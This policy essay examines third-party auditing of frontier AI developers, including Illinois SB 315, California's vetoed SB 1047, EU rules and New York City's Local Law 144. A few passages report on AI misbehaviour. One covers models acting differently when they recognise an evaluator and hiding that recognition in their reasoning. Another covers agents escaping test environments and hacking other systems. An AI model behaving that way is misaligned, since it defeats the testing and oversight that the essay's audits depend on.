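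Some developers now say they want audits to be compulsory. OpenAI has endorsed a federal bill that would require them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and Anthropic published its own proposal for mandatory outside testing in June. A company that fears falling behind its competitors might prefer a rule that applies to all of them to an audit of itself alone. A company could also support a bill it did not expect to pass, to improve its reputation without being audited, and legislators have removed audit clauses from several earlier bills. Anthropic's support is more credible than OpenAI's because it has already given outside evaluators access to the company, and this access is permanent according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

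Anthropic's example also weakens every excuse based on circumstances. It has valuable secrets, faces the same competitors and shortage of auditors, and works without agreed criteria, yet it has gone much further than other developers, evidently because its management wanted to. The obstacles make an audit burdensome enough that a developer will put it off unless it has strong outside pressure or unusual motivation, and few have had either.

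Pressure for outside scrutiny often seems to come late. Brundage asked several AI systems to score how closely outsiders had examined various technologies over time. In their scores, scrutiny either jumped after an accident that killed many people or rose slowly over decades. He warns readers not to take the details seriously, and scores generated this way are weak evidence. But they fit the histories of aviation and financial auditing, where the 737 MAX crashes and the collapse of Enron led to new rules.

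### The case for waiting

Developers may have been right to hold off on audits, even if their motives were mixed. Deep audits create a security risk because a spy could bribe or hack anyone who can see a model's weights or training methods. If 500 employees can already see the training code, adding five auditors increases that number by only 1 per cent. But an auditor who works for several developers is an especially attractive target, since one theft could expose all of their secrets. Companies can reduce the risk by lending auditors laptops, vetting them as they would employees and withholding the weights unless a particular check requires them. Reading what a grader received, for example, does not require the weights. The security risk is therefore a good reason not to give every auditor white-box access, but a weak reason to refuse an AAL-2 audit.

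Fixed costs are a more lasting problem. An audit fee that OpenAI would barely notice could drive a small competitor out of the market, and a rule meant to restrain large companies would then benefit them. Desai warns that smaller firms may be unable to afford assurance and wants requirements to match the risks. This objection is much weaker if only frontier developers need an audit, because they can easily afford one. Small companies that buy someone else's model and make it much more capable are a harder case. Brundage and colleagues count them as frontier developers, and a few might struggle to pay.

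A bad audit can be worse than none if it makes people less careful. Arthur Andersen's approval helped Enron deceive investors, and Desai describes how customers could mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. Tests of AI models can also mislead if the model recognises the tester. In August, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, reported that leading models behaved differently depending on who they thought was asking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer show in their reasoning that they have recognised the person. The effects were small on average, but auditors who introduced themselves might see a slightly more cautious model than customers would.

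Advocates of audits can reply that the public already relies on developers' own assurances, which are no more reliable, and that a report can state its assurance level and everything it left out. Training records are also the same no matter who reads them. But the objection is a serious one for the audits most likely to come first. Companies that must hire an auditor within weeks, with no definition of what counts as an auditor, will find it easiest to buy a quick, shallow audit. Brundage himself worries about "zillions of low-grade audits" from firms rushing to meet unrealistic deadlines.

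The best argument for delay is that nobody knew what to audit. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take or how to test for them. Rules written then might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, hoping the evidence would show what to regulate.

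That was a reasonable fear. An audit standard from early 2024 would probably have concentrated on pretraining and said little about whether graders could see a model's reasoning, because models that reason at length before answering were not yet on sale. Auditors following it might still be checking the wrong things. However, the argument applies to binding rules, not to voluntary audits. Developers could have invited auditors to work out which questions mattered, as METR did in 2025 when it asked Anthropic about pressure on the chain of thought. Waiting for the standards to mature also delays the experience that would help people write them.

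Amodei no longer thinks disclosure is enough. He now wants a qualified third party to test the most powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three), and he wants the government to be able to block models that fail. His proposal is mostly about the finished model, so even if Congress adopted all of it, an auditor might still need the developer's permission to see how the model was trained.

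## Laws that require audits of AI

An auditor needs a developer's permission to read its training records, unless a law grants access. Illinois has passed the first American law that might do so. Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out that California and New York already had similar laws on frontier AI, but without audits.

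### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to a company only if it has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any reinforcement learning, and it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations in the earlier example would be too small. A company with little revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, could train a model far above the compute threshold and remain exempt.

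The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The audit therefore does not cover biased answers or unlicensed training data.

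That section requires a developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of its internal risk assessments, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

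Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including the unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer can make them read these on its premises and restrict their note-taking. Their report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also describe the auditors' methods, the information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

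Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a copy of it and a summary, and send the copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what it removed and why. Officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version, so they may know little more than the public about the evidence behind a critical finding.

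Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat, where this arrangement worked badly.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs less than the maximum fine for a first violation. Since the Act does not specify a level of assurance, a company that cared only about money would buy an AAL-1 audit rather than a deeper one.

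### A weak framework that passes

The main limit of the Illinois audit is that the developer writes most of the criteria. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no standard for how good the tests or safeguards must be. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit relatively modest for this reason and warns that nobody can meaningfully audit a commitment such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

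Suppose Developer A's framework states that its safety team will judge whether a model gives significant help with biological weapons, that the company will apply whatever safeguards it considers appropriate, and that it may consult outside experts. Before a release, the team spends an afternoon on the question, consults no outside experts, and writes a one-page memo concluding that the model is not dangerous. The auditor finds a published framework that addresses all ten subjects, a memo showing that the team made its judgement, and a manager with authority over the process, so Developer A has substantially complied.

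Developer B promises that two outside teams will each test every model for four weeks before release. It releases five models in a year, so it owes 40 team-weeks of testing, but it provides 39 because one team had only three weeks with one model. The auditor has to decide whether this is a material deviation. If it is, the published report will show a failing at B and none at A, and the attorney general can seek a penalty from B, even though B tested its models far more thoroughly than A did.

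B's lawyers would probably advise it to remove the numbers from its framework. The Act allows this if the company publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to replace its promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing would also have been legal under the Act.

The auditor could still criticise Developer A, for example by writing that an afternoon is too short, because the report must assess internal controls in detail. But A would face no penalty for having a poor framework as long as it had followed it, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to keep the criticism mild.

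The framework also affects whether the audit would uncover a fault like the exposed chain of thought. If the developer has written in it that it relies on its models' reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour, the auditor can reasonably ask whether training has made that reasoning unreliable, and can demand the graders' inputs as necessary material. If the framework does not mention the subject, the developer has good grounds to refuse to provide them. The ban on misleading statements might not help, because it exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, as Anthropic's mistaken claim about its training may well have been.

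### The audits that California and New York dropped

California came close to requiring stricter audits two years earlier. In August 2024, its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required audits starting in January 2026. (Amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* had proposed starting in 2028.) The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) differs from the Illinois law in several ways that matter to auditors.

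| | California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Illinois SB 315 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who needs an audit** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs, and of some models fine-tuned from them | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million |
| **How specific the safety policy must be** | Specific enough for a third party to check easily | No requirement |
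| **Rules for auditors** | Regulations issued by a state agency | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| **Report available to the attorney general** | Unredacted, on request | Redacted |
| **Fines for auditors** | Yes, for intentional or reckless breaches | None |
| **Fines for developers** | Up to 10 per cent of the model's compute cost, then 30 per cent, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, with no need to show harm |

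California's requirement that a policy be specific would have kept Developer A from passing so easily. Illinois has the better rule on fines, though. A missed audit seldom causes immediate harm, so under SB 1047 the attorney general would often have had to rely on a court order instead of a fine.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes Newsom's objection that the bill was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". That passage does not mention audits, so the veto is weak evidence that Newsom objected to them.

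Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended third-party assessments. In response, the committee proposed adding annual audits to the next bill, SB 53. Auditors would have checked only whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, rather than 2026 as previously proposed, to give the auditing industry time to grow. Two industry associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of trade groups wanted changes. These groups took their positions before the committee's amendments, so they were not objecting specifically to audits. The law California eventually adopted does not require audits, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms.

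According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York also passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act, then quietly removed it after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence.

### The fight over auditors in Illinois

The Illinois bill was vague at first. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, said in a committee hearing in May that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and the non-profit Secure AI all asked for changes. Amendments then clarified who could do an audit, what it should include and how to protect company secrets, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)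 also lists Curran among the co-sponsors.

Industry associations still wanted a veto. Bos (2026), writing for the trade association NetChoice in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request*, said that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". Three days later, CCIA, another association, made the same argument in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). Both associations complained, in almost identical sentences, that no "credible or standardized ecosystem" of auditors exists, so their letters should count as one objection. CCIA suggested that Illinois first study whether audits were feasible, as Virginia had decided to do.

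Frontier AI has no generally accepted auditing standards and no licences for auditors, as the associations say. This would be a strong objection to a law that required auditors to judge whether a model was safe enough, but it is much weaker against the audit in SB 315. Accountants and certifiers already know how to check whether a company followed its written procedures, and they can hire AI specialists for the technical parts. Developers and auditors also have until 2028 to prepare. The White House's agreement with six companies, including Google and Meta, gave them until the end of December to hire an auditor, which suggests that auditors are available.

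Startups had a different complaint. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of them, told senators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. But a company that reaches the threshold of $500 million in revenue can afford both a lawyer and an auditor. Kudon said that $500 million would soon not be much money in AI, but legislators can raise the threshold if too many small companies reach it.

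Anthropic and OpenAI both testified in favour of the bill. OpenAI argued for a common national standard that would cover only the most capable models. Anthropic already lets outside reviewers see internal evidence, so a mandatory audit would disrupt it less than it would most competitors. Anthropic's support is still evidence that a frontier developer considers the requirement workable.

Developers' lawyers see the audits as a legal risk and are preparing for them. The law firm Cooley warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit, and suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires one. A trial could lead a company to fix real problems, but the company would also learn which promises to drop from its framework.

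### Outside evaluation in Europe

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than the Illinois law but does not require an annual audit of their developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, but may do all the testing itself. It must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

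Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code suggests a public call lasting 20 working days as one way to search, which should make this exemption harder to abuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. The evaluators need not examine training records, so a developer can meet all of these commitments without a process audit.

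Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information from AI developers, evaluate their models or appoint independent experts to evaluate them, and access the models' source code. Developers must keep documentation that includes a description of their training methods, so the Commission could ask what the graders received. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3 per cent of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois.

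But the Commission does not have to inspect anybody, so a developer that raises no suspicion may never have an outsider look at its records. Every company covered by the Illinois law, by contrast, can expect an audit each year. The Commission does appear willing to use its powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers over finished products are strong, but its powers during development are much weaker.

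### Bills in Congress

No federal law requires audits of frontier developers. Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and have models evaluated. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its evaluators would lack fixed criteria. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give officials a strong bargaining position, because a developer that refused to answer questions could not sell its product. But a check at release could come too late to examine training as it happened.

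The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It is the closest of the three to a process audit, since the evaluators could see how staff train and approve models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Under another draft, the Great American AI Act, large frontier developers would hire private auditors, called "independent verification organizations", which the federal government would license and oversee (DLA Piper, 2026). Licensing would address much of NetChoice's complaint and rule out auditors like Curran's neighbour, but developers could still look for the most lenient licensed firm.

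A federal law might also replace the audit that Illinois requires. Under SB 315, the state can accept compliance with an equivalent federal regime. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this regime must include independent audits, a condition missing from the comparable provisions in California and New York. Congress could override the Illinois condition, although none of the three major proposals would displace stronger state laws.

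### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a mandate can fail even when the audit is simple. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The main calculation in a Local Law 144 audit is an impact ratio. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply with the law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply. The audit tests the finished product and need not explain how the developer built it.

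For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for these disclosures. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others could decide that the law did not apply to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and the city interpreted this narrowly. A tool counts only if its score is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters give the score no more weight than an interview, and an outsider cannot easily check this. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance",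 because a missing audit could mean either that an employer is breaking the law or that it is exempt. This discretion may also explain why the published ratios were so good, since an employer with a bad ratio had more reason to conclude that it was exempt.

The city did little to find out which employers were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement during the law's first two years. The department responsible had received only two complaints about the tools, and hotline staff misdirected 75 per cent of the comptroller's test calls. The department had examined 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

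Relying on complaints was a poor strategy, because applicants rarely know that a program has scored them, let alone whether anyone audited it. The penalties were also small, at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, though they could accumulate daily. An employer therefore risked little by publishing no audit results, and might attract unwelcome attention by publishing bad ones.

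Illinois has avoided the worst of this. It uses numerical thresholds, and its agency will publish a list of developers that have filed the required statement, so anyone will be able to see whether a listed company has published an audit. However, the state may not know how much compute a developer used for training. A company slightly above 10²⁶ operations could use a favourable counting method to stay off the list, and the penalty for operating without the statement is only $1,000 a day. The largest developers are too prominent to pretend they are exempt, but this could matter for the next few companies to reach the frontier.

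### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has a better record of getting companies audited. It requires yearly independent audits of all online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits cover how services handle illegal content, advertising, recommendation algorithms and risks to society, and are not specifically about AI. Platforms cannot decide for themselves that the law does not apply to them. Zalando and Amazon challenged their designations in court and lost in 2025.

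EU rules require these audits to provide "reasonable assurance", a demanding level in the auditing profession, and each auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Platforms must also publish how they plan to deal with the auditors' recommendations. The first reports appeared in late 2024. The auditors, mostly large accounting and consulting firms, approved much of what they examined but also reported publicly that clients had breached particular duties.

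The main weakness of these audits is their criteria. The Act requires a platform to "diligently" assess risks such as harm to children or elections, but it does not define how much work that requires. Auditors therefore relied partly on the platforms' own benchmarks and definitions, much as an Illinois auditor will have to rely on a developer's framework. In some reports, they also declined to give a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, where a second opinion would have been particularly useful.

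Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt had also warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that letting platforms choose and pay their auditors could let them capture those auditors. The Act limits the other work an auditor can do for a client. But nobody has rechecked the auditors' work the way the engineers in Gujarat did, so it is unclear how many failures the auditors missed.

In December 2025, the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, ordering X to pay €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It had opened that investigation in December 2023, before any audit report existed. The heaviest sanction therefore came from a regulator that could gather evidence itself, though the audits may have led platforms to make less visible improvements.

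### What would make a mandate work

A useful law must give auditors criteria that the developer did not write. Nobody can yet specify in law how safe a frontier model must be, but legislators could require answers to a few factual questions. Did any grader receive the model's chain of thought? Which models did staff use before anyone had tested them for dangerous abilities? Did the auditor choose the sample of training records from a complete list? Auditors could answer these questions at every developer, whatever its framework contained. Legislators could also copy California's requirement that a policy be specific enough to check.

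The regulator should decide who needs an audit, as the Commission does for platforms, and should be able to verify the numbers it uses. For frontier developers, it would need records of chips and computing time, not just a company's statement of how many operations it used. A threshold based only on compute, set at a level few companies reach, would also cover a developer with no sales.

Enforcement has to address bad audits as well as missing ones. Illinois will notice if Google does not publish a report, but it has no obvious way to tell that an auditor spent two days on a job that needed two months. The attorney general should be able to read the whole report and have another team repeat part of the work. A fine linked to revenue would make it harder for a developer to treat the penalty as a business expense.

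A mandate also needs competent auditors, and registration alone will not provide them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes a proposal to make AI auditors register with the state and provide details of their protocols before doing any audit that state law requires. Registration would help to identify who was doing the audits, but a licence that required auditors to find planted faults would be more useful.

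Illinois can make some progress before 2028 without passing another law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. The agency could recommend a minimum level of assurance and ask auditors to list all the commitments in a framework that are too vague to check. Developer A would still pass its audit, but people could see from the published report how little it had promised.
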